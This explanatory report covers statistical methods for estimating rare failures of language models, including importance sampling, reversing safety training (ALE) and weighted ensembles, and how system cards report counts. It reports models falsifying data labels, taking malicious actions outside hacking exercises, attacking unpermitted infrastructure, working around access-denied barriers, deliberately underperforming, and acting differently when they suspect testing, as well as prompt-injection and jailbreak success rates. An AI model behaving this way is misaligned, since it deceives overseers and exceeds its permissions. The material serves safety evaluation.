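The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the far tail resembles that of a *Gumbel distribution*, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. The theory also allows two other tail shapes, so the line is an assumption.

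Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which the top 1% of queries fail with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast failure probability is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

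Queries other than the worst one also add to the risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from the same line.

The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The method therefore tends to overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it.

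However, some forecasts had very large errors. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's token probabilities, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran 10,000 queries at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the experiment took at least a million runs.

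All the forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This will often be untrue, because attackers change their queries when old ones stop working and ordinary users find new uses for a system. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of no more than about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would take six.

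### Importance sampling

For a failure that one query produces only rarely, the main alternative to counting is *importance sampling*. The tester draws runs from a different model, the *proposal*, which fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. If the real system produces output x with probability p(x) and the proposal produces it with probability q(x), the estimate from k runs is

P̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

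where h(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the run's *weight*. An output that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth of a failure. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so computing the weight requires the token probabilities of both models. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the real system can.

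Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 runs, in one of two forms. Form A has a probability of 0.002% and form B 0.008%. One proposal amplifies both forms equally, and another amplifies only form A:

| | Real system | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 0.002% | 5% | 0.0004 | 25% | 0.00008 |
| Form B | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 0.008% | 1 |

A thousand runs of the balanced proposal produce about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.0004. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.01%, which is correct, with a relative standard error of about 5.5%. Direct counting would take 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

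The lopsided proposal also produces about 250 failures, but in 92% of batches they are all of form A, and the estimate is 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other batches, form B appears once and adds 0.1 percentage points, which makes the estimate ten times too high. These errors cancel on average, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. The relative standard error is 280%, hardly better than the 316% from counting failures in 1,000 runs of the real system.

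Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two requirements for a good proposal. If μ is the true failure rate and r is the proposal's, the variance from N runs is

Var(P̂) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term shrinks as the proposal fails more often. The quantity χ² measures how much the mix of failures differs between the proposal and the real system. It is 0 for the balanced proposal and about 2,000 for the lopsided one.

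A tester can't reliably detect this problem from the runs. The usual check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failure. It falls when a few failures have most of the total weight. In 92% of the lopsided batches, every observed failure has the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of observed failures, its highest possible value. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't use this check to certify coverage of failures that never appeared.

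### Steering, and reversing a model's training

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes between its input and output. To keep the proposal close to the real model, they can mix in some of the real model's token probabilities at each step, or switch back to the real model after the opening tokens. They choose the settings using a pilot on 10% of the queries.

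Angell and colleagues' estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and they report estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 runs. The direct counts are a weak check on probabilities that low, because they came from only 10,000 runs per query. A query with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one failure, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out queries whose direct count was zero.

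Angell and colleagues then used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of the 25 versions. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a deployment in which people phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their method, which would estimate the probability for each query, with extreme value forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which would cover queries nobody has tried.

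Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), derives its proposal distribution from the model's own training history. Safety training makes failures rarer by changing the probability of each next token. ALE measures that change, reverses it by an adjustable amount, set by α, and estimates the failure rate where failures are common enough to count. Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the original model. Values above 0 go beyond the original model and make failures even more frequent.

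The logarithm of the failure rate rises in a roughly straight line with α, then flattens as the rate approaches 100%. ALE needs a measurement near the top of the straight part. To choose α without judging any outputs, the researchers generate 128 runs at each of several values and compute how far the token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They then judge one batch of 1,024 runs at the chosen value. For the secret-token task, this was α = 4.5, and 124 of the runs failed.

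The same batch supplies the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its proportional change with α is the average of theirs, and the token probabilities give that change for each sampled failure. If the rate at α* is P* and the slope is s, the estimated rate at another value β is

P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s)

Suppose the slope for the secret-token task is 1.6. The trained model, at β = −1, then has an estimated failure rate of 12.1% × e^−8.8, or about one in 55,000. With a slope of 1.7, it would be about one in 95,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate considerably.

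ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count in 37 of 41 tests on short pieces of code, for rates down to about one in 100,000. Some of the direct counts contained as few as five failures, so they are themselves uncertain by a factor of two or three.

The batch also yields an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, and Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two estimates. The table below gives each one as a multiple of the direct count for five of their tests on complete functions. Coverage is the share of the real model's failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures.

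| Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE's line | Importance sampling, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When the amplified runs missed the real failures, importance sampling behaved like the lopsided proposal above, with estimates that were usually far too low and once 11 times too high. The estimate in the first row was 77 times too low, yet its 95% bootstrap interval, which couldn't account for forms of failure missing from the batch, ran only from 0.008 to 0.020 times the direct count. When coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling was more accurate than the line. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but it doesn't show which one to believe. That depends on coverage, and measuring coverage requires the direct count that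 the method is meant to replace.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to serve as the proposal and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. They chose events whose true rates they could calculate precisely from the model's token probabilities, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in a short text, even if the word never appeared. For events between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, their method used less than 1/800 of the computation that direct counting would take, including training. The training makes the method wasteful for more common events. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, it needed 96 runs instead of 1,156, but the total computation was about 60 times that of direct counting.

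### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted ensemble* sampling draws texts from the real model, so it needs no proposal. The model writes many texts in parallel, and the program pauses it at intervals to shift computation toward the texts that seem most likely to end in failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted the method from physics simulations.

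Suppose eight partial texts each have a weight of 1/8, and one of them looks suspicious. The program makes four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and replaces the other seven with four texts drawn from those seven, each with a weight of 7/32. There are still eight texts and the weights add up to 1, but half of the remaining computation now goes into continuing the suspicious text. Each of its copies that ends in failure adds 1/32 to the estimate.

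The estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the texts, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Early in a text, Liu and colleagues group texts by the model's internal activations, because the first few words may show no sign of failure. Later they switch to the score that defines the failure.

The method was tested on a small model that writes children's stories, with a classifier to detect toxic ones. For one prompt, a direct count of about a million stories put the rate of toxic stories at 1.24 per 100,000. Each method was then repeated 40 times, with 14,336 stories per estimate. All figures in the table are per 100,000, and the direct-counting row is calculated from the binomial formula.

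| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by score only | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.0 |
| Steered importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 |

The best grouping was as precise as direct counting with about twice as many runs, a much smaller gain than those reported for the other methods in their own tests. Grouping by score alone and steering were both less precise than direct counting. Liu and colleagues emphasize that their best average was within 4% of the direct count, compared with 35% for steering. But these are averages of 40 noisy estimates, with standard errors of about 26% and 47% of the true rate, so the difference could easily be chance. A single estimate from any of these methods would be unreliable with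 this number of stories.

A clearer advantage of weighted ensemble is that a tester can reuse the runs if the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The saved weighted ensemble runs gave an estimate within about 2% of the new rate. The saved steering runs gave an estimate 58% too low, because the researchers had tuned the steering to the old definition.

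Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use another method from physics. They repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors the rare property. They then reweight the accepted texts to estimate how often a small story model writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known rates, it never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000.

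### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation across queries | token probabilities, or many runs per query | measuring hundreds of queries | deployment queries differ from test queries |
| Steered importance sampling | the model's internals | a pilot, then about 500 to 1,000 runs per query | the proposal misses some forms of failure |
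| ALE | token probabilities before and after training | an unjudged scan, then 1,024 judged runs | the line bends, or the slope is wrong |
| Weighted ensemble | the model's internals, for the best grouping | as many runs as the tester chooses | poor grouping makes it worse than counting |

Only a model's developer or someone testing a freely downloadable model can use most of these methods. A customer who sees only a system's replies can count failures directly or run each query many times and extrapolate.

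ALE reduces the amount of judging more than the amount of computing. For 29 of its 41 tests, it used about 50,000 runs in total and needed 14,000 of them judged, while importance sampling with a judged pilot used 56,000 runs and needed them all judged. The saving is valuable if a person or an expensive model does the judging, but small if a simple program does.

All these experiments used single replies, many of them very short. A weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the proposal and the real model accumulate over a long text and make the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. The methods may work for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, but there is no evidence of that yet.

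### When the judge errs more often than the system

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In 100,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good runs. The reported failure rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is a real failure. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 1.18%.

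*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship. If θ is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures the judge catches (its *sensitivity*) and f is the share of good runs it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

R = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (R − f)/(s − f)

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a calibration set (a sample of runs whose correct labels are known), applying the correction, and reporting a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate. A requirement that less than 0.1% of runs fail would become a requirement that the judge flag less than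 1.089% of them.

When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in f, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If f were really 0.9%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 0.21%, and if it were 1.1%, the result would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to pairs of similar peer-review comments, sets negative results to zero. Its judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable when measuring something common, but it is much larger than a failure rate of 0.1%. Measuring an f of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 correctly labeled good runs.

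Having people check every flagged run usually takes less work. In the example, they would review 1,089 runs and confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity, s = 90%, gives an estimate of 100 failures in 100,000 runs. This estimate no longer depends on f, but it still depends on s, and estimating s requires known failures that resemble the ones the judge might miss.

A judge with low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about 20% of the defects in conversations with a transaction agent. By its rough calculation, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula can recover a rate for that set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because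 their difference is the denominator.

The same paper describes an alternative that avoids estimating s and f separately. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the two sets of runs. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, a human-labeled sample of a few hundred runs would probably contain no failures to start from.

Testers who reuse s and f for a new model also assume that the judge errs equally often on both models. This may be false if the new model fails in new ways or writes more persuasively.

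Importance sampling doesn't remove judge error either. The balanced proposal above produces about 750 good runs in 1,000. A judge with an f of 1% would flag seven or eight of them, each with a weight of about 1.33, adding a percentage point to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Reweighting recovers the rate at which the judge would flag runs of the real system, including false flags. This is a good reason to test the rarest events with exact checks, as Reichherzer and colleagues did with a code parser and executable tests.

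Judge error also complicates the finding that Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered 74% of harmful requests. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag in 10,000 runs, even if the model always refused. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests got a flag, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one run in 50,000. Judge error therefore probably explains only part of Llama's 74%, unless Llama's refusals are harder to judge.

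### Scoring the estimators

When researchers compare these methods, common measures of error can favor bad estimators. Squared relative error, (estimate/truth − 1)², is 81 for an estimate ten times too high but never more than 1 for one that is too low. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore score better than one that was exactly right 98% of the time and ten times too high otherwise. Yang and colleagues also point out that a few huge overestimates can dominate the average and may not appear in a limited number of repeats.

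They instead measure error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true value, and report the size of error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. A value of 1 means that 95% are within a factor of ten. With 128 runs per estimate after training, their method averaged 1.17 on events rarer than one in 10 million. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, which is reasonable for a safety test but makes it impossible to rank methods that often return zero.

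Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

B = ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at p = 0. Multiplying the loss by q^(α−2) makes a given relative error cost about the same whether the event is rare or very rare. The loss is always lowest when the estimate equals the true rate, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*. The exponent α sets the relative cost of overestimates and underestimates. With ε negligibly small, the losses for an error of a factor of ten are:

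| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The choice of α can change which method wins. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on small language models, where the rare event was that a random input made a particular token the model's top choice. At α = 1.5, their own method was best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method won because it tended to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at that setting. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release may reasonably prefer the ranking at α = 2, while someone with a limited budget for investigating risks may prefer the one at α = 1.5. Choosing α before seeing the results keeps researchers from picking the value that favors their method.

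The "true" rates in such comparisons are also estimates. Parulekar and Liu estimated theirs from about 4.3 billion random inputs, among which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times. The estimated rate of such an event has a relative standard error of 48%, so small differences between methods on the rarest events may reflect errors in the reference rates.

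## How many runs published evaluations make and report

The estimators in the previous section are still mainly research tools. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that when developers test a new model for safety, they usually run it many times, judge each run and count the failures. Developers publish many of the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany a model's release. The cards don't always give the number of runs behind each rate, and the same rate can mean different things.

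Two OpenAI system cards report a rate of 0.17% from samples of different sizes. In the card for o1, a 2024 model, a monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses to 100,000 prompts as deceptive. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.15% to 0.20% for o1 and 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra. The o1 rate is also an average over many prompts, while Astra's comes from one simulated research task.

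### Counts in one system card

The Astra card, from September 2026, includes tests by OpenAI and outside groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. The table's last column gives Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Test of Astra | Runs | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehavior in a simulated deployment (OpenAI) | 54,218 tasks, one run each | 34 | 0.045% to 0.088% |
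| Falsifying data labels (Apollo) | 10,000 | 17 | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| The same, with the harm explained (Apollo) | 20,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.02% |
| Malicious actions in hacking exercises (UK AI Security Institute) | 499 | 60 | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| The same, with internet access more explicitly ruled out | 500 | 2 | 0.1% to 1.4% |

For the simulated deployment, OpenAI used past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every conversation, while another model simulated the replies from tools. A monitor then flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. In a later comparison on 50,319 tasks, another new model, GPT-6 Sol, received 42 flags, 36% fewer than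 GPT-5.6 Sol's 66, with an interval of 6% to 57%. Both new models therefore seem better than the old one, but the counts don't show which of the two is better.

The test ran each task only once, so it can't show whether Astra misbehaves every time on the 34 flagged tasks or only occasionally on thousands of tasks. OpenAI could find out with little extra compute by rerunning the flagged tasks.

The monitor's mistakes could also make the improvement look smaller than it is. If 20 of each model's flags were false, the true counts would be 14 and 53, a reduction of 74%.

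Apollo matched the number of runs to the failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to put its rate between 27% and 46%. With Astra, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of containing no falsified labels, and Apollo might then have reported 0%. There were no failures in the 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the earlier rate, Apollo would have expected about 34 failures, so the explanation almost certainly made falsification rarer.

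### Reading a result of 0%

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack a target it had no permission to touch. The test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 55.4% of runs and Astra in 0%. The text of the card gives these percentages without the number of runs, so a reader can't directly calculate an upper limit on Astra's true attack rate.

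Other percentages from the same test imply a minimum number of runs, if each is a simple share of the runs. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time, a figure that requires at least 75 runs. With no attacks on the infrastructure in 75 runs, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is 3.9%. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which requires at least 401 runs, perhaps spread over several levels of reasoning effort. If there were no attacks in those runs either, the upper limit falls to 0.7%.

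The result therefore shows that Astra attacks this infrastructure far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be expected to attack about 42 times in 75 runs. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test covers only two planted services.

The UK AI Security Institute's test shows why the warning matters. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project outside the exercise. OpenAI could have repeated its own test any number of times without discovering this behavior. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not know how much that suspicion affected its actions.

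Changes to a test can also move a result by more than its confidence interval suggests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the card gives 55.4% for what appears to be the same infrastructure test. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. The definitions or settings may differ, and a confidence interval for any one of these figures would not account for that.

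Small percentages also need care when compared with zero. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without special instructions and in 0.3% of runs when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The policy may not have made Astra more disruptive, since one disruption in about 300 runs would produce 0.3%.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest tested effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer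 cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's card for the model gave little or no estimate of how much its behavior changed.

OpenAI tried one check of this kind by removing the deployment tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The check can't remove tasks on which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

### What counts as a success

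The number of attempts affects the meaning of a score as well as its precision. ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark in the Astra card, gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known software vulnerabilities. It combines everything the attempts achieved, and a vulnerability gets full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code. Astra scored 100%. A model with a 50% chance of running code on each attempt would score at least 97% on average, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model succeeds every time.

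The security company Irregular reports that Astra solved nine of the ten long hacking exercises in CyScenarioBench at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to a defender worried about a patient attacker, who needs only one success, and the second to someone paying for each attempt.

For a model that has to resist attacks, more attempts make the test harder. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, Astra's 8.5% implies an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt.

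Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports a similar test from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, attackers who adapted their methods had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. To compare 0.41% with Astra's 8.5%, a reader would need to know whether each figure counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success, and whether the attacks were equally strong.

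Related tasks can also make a benchmark look larger than it is. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of its 262 instances within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The instances come from only 19 programs, so an interval for GPT-5.6 Sol that treated them as independent tasks would probably be too narrow.

### Reporting practice and official guidance

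*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that evaluators already have suitable statistical methods but use them unevenly, and calls for a common framework. Reporting varies even within the Astra card, which gives 95% intervals for its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), raw counts for Apollo's test, and only percentages in the text for several other tests.

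An interval can also be the wrong width. In one test, OpenAI asked models to underperform deliberately on 400 questions, took three samples per question, and reported Wilson intervals. If OpenAI pooled the samples and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.55, as in the earlier coding example, intervals meant to cover similar questions should be about 45% wider than those reported.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulties. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, recommends running identical tasks repeatedly and also varying the conditions. The site documents its corrections, including the one to the outcome-consistency metric. The maintainers also found two problems that more runs would not have fixed. Agents could sometimes read the correct answers to GAIA questions, and a missing software component made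 agents fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet.

Official guidance includes a 2026 NIST draft called the TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Pan and colleagues list its four stages: state the objectives, build an evaluation for the context, apply the measurements, and question the evidence. An evaluator following this order would decide what the result is for before choosing the number of runs. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of k runs succeed. With the UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool, the number of runs instead depends on the results as they arrive.

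### When a few runs are enough

Cost is an obvious reason to make fewer runs. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts the average cost of one task in its index at $26.54 and the average time at 44 minutes. At that price, running 500 tasks once each would cost about $13,000. Nine such sweeps, the number Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for detecting a 2-point difference, would cost about $119,000 per agent. Running a single task 300 times, enough to put an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate if no run fails, would cost about $8,000.

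Outside testers also have little time; Apollo had three days with Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began on October 26, with preliminary findings due four days later. An early variant, with the separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. More repetitions on the first variant would have been of little use, because SecureBio needed to test the new one.

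Large differences take few runs to detect. In one of OpenAI's tests, models ran into barriers such as access-denied errors. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. About 15 runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The estimate of Astra's rate would still be imprecise, since three attempts in 15 runs give an interval of 7% to 45%. Detecting the difference between 0.063% and 0.135% in the simulated deployment with the same chance of success takes about 30,000 tasks per model.

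An evaluator with a limited budget may also learn more from testing new situations than from repeating the same ones. The infrastructure test and the institute's hacking exercises gave opposite impressions of Astra, and neither could have replaced the other. More runs are most useful when a rare failure would be serious, when two systems perform similarly, or when someone plans to rely on the system for one particular task. Whatever number of runs evaluators choose, publishing "17 of 10,000" instead of "0.17%" takes no extra work and lets readers calculate the uncertainty.

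## Defining the baseline: what counts as normal

Apollo's count of 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs can also serve as a baseline for later tests of Astra. A count of 20 in another 10,000 runs of the same task would not suggest that anything had changed. But it would be a clear anomaly in the version of the task that explained the harm of false data, where Astra had no failures in 20,000 runs. Whether a result is normal therefore depends on the conditions of the test.

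Even a setting that operators change to save money can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. One copy was trained only on correct advice, while another was trained on answers of which 75% were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested whether the copies would take resources or access beyond what their task needed. With reasoning on, the harmfully trained copy's share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower than the other's, a difference within chance. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower. An operator who recorded a baseline with reasoning on would need a new one after switching it off.

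### What to compare with

The choice of reference determines what an alarm means.

| Reference | What a difference from it suggests |
|---|---|
| A fixed earlier version | the system is no longer the one that somebody approved |
| A rolling window of recent results | something changed recently |
| A same-against-same comparison | the difference is larger than chance usually produces |
| A set of approved action sequences | the agent did something it had not done in the recorded runs |
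| A person or a predecessor system | the new system is better or worse than what it replaces |

**A fixed version** can mislead if it differs from the current system in more than one way. Kaplan's original Qwen model refused 87% of 35 harmful requests. The copy trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and a copy trained only on harmful advice refused 62%. Measured against the original, the harmful training seems to have cost 25 points. Measured against the other copy, it cost 16, because fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals. (With 35 requests, the gap between the first two figures could be chance.)

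**A rolling window** suits sudden changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider. They recorded the probabilities of possible first tokens in the reply and compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They flagged a change when the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Two days after a permanent change, both sets contain only the new behavior and the difference disappears, so an operator who misses the first alert will not get another.

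Slow drift may never trigger an alert if each week is compared only with the week before. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a week and its failure rate rises by half a point each week, from 5% to 15% over 20 weeks. The expected rise from one week to the next is at most about half a standard error, but comparing the last week with the first would show a gap of more than seven standard errors.

**Testing the same model twice** measures the noise. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice. On the questions about resources, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. But the original model's results varied by up to 3 points between servers. Two back-to-back sets of runs on one server would not show that variation, so a tester might later mistake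 a change of server for a change in the model.

A finding of no difference also means less when the test has low statistical power. With reasoning on, Kaplan's resource questions could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points in the Qwen model. For the harmful requests, the smallest shift that could be reliably detected was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

**Approved action sequences** define normal by what an agent has done before. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and consults the relevant departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis splits each sequence into shorter units, such as a symptom lookup followed by orthopedics, and checks whether each unit has appeared before. Checking complete sequences would raise an alarm the first time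 the agent consulted the two departments in a new order. A language model then checks whether each unit fits the case, since foot pain should not lead to the ear, nose and throat department.

The order of steps does matter in other jobs. In a security exercise at a technology company, one attack made a vulnerability-scanning agent write its report before running the check that the report depended on. TraceAegis learns which orders are acceptable from recorded runs, and later runs never cancel a relationship it has learned. If one of the recorded runs was an attack, its steps will stay approved no matter how many clean runs follow.

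**A predecessor** can be a misleading baseline if it was faulty. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 37.8% of the time with the June version. In a case they examined, the March version had found the right answer, but the program around it could not read the answer's format. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from formatting. Comparisons with people can also mislead. If a company's staff handle the complaints that its agent passes on, their cases are harder, so equal success rates would mean that the staff are doing better.

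### A draft procedure

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, describes a procedure for testing the systems that monitor language models. The tester records a baseline and then introduces a fault at a known time. The document, dated August 11, is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard itself, it expires in February 2027, and its terms allow others to cite it only as "work in progress".

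The procedure has six main parts:

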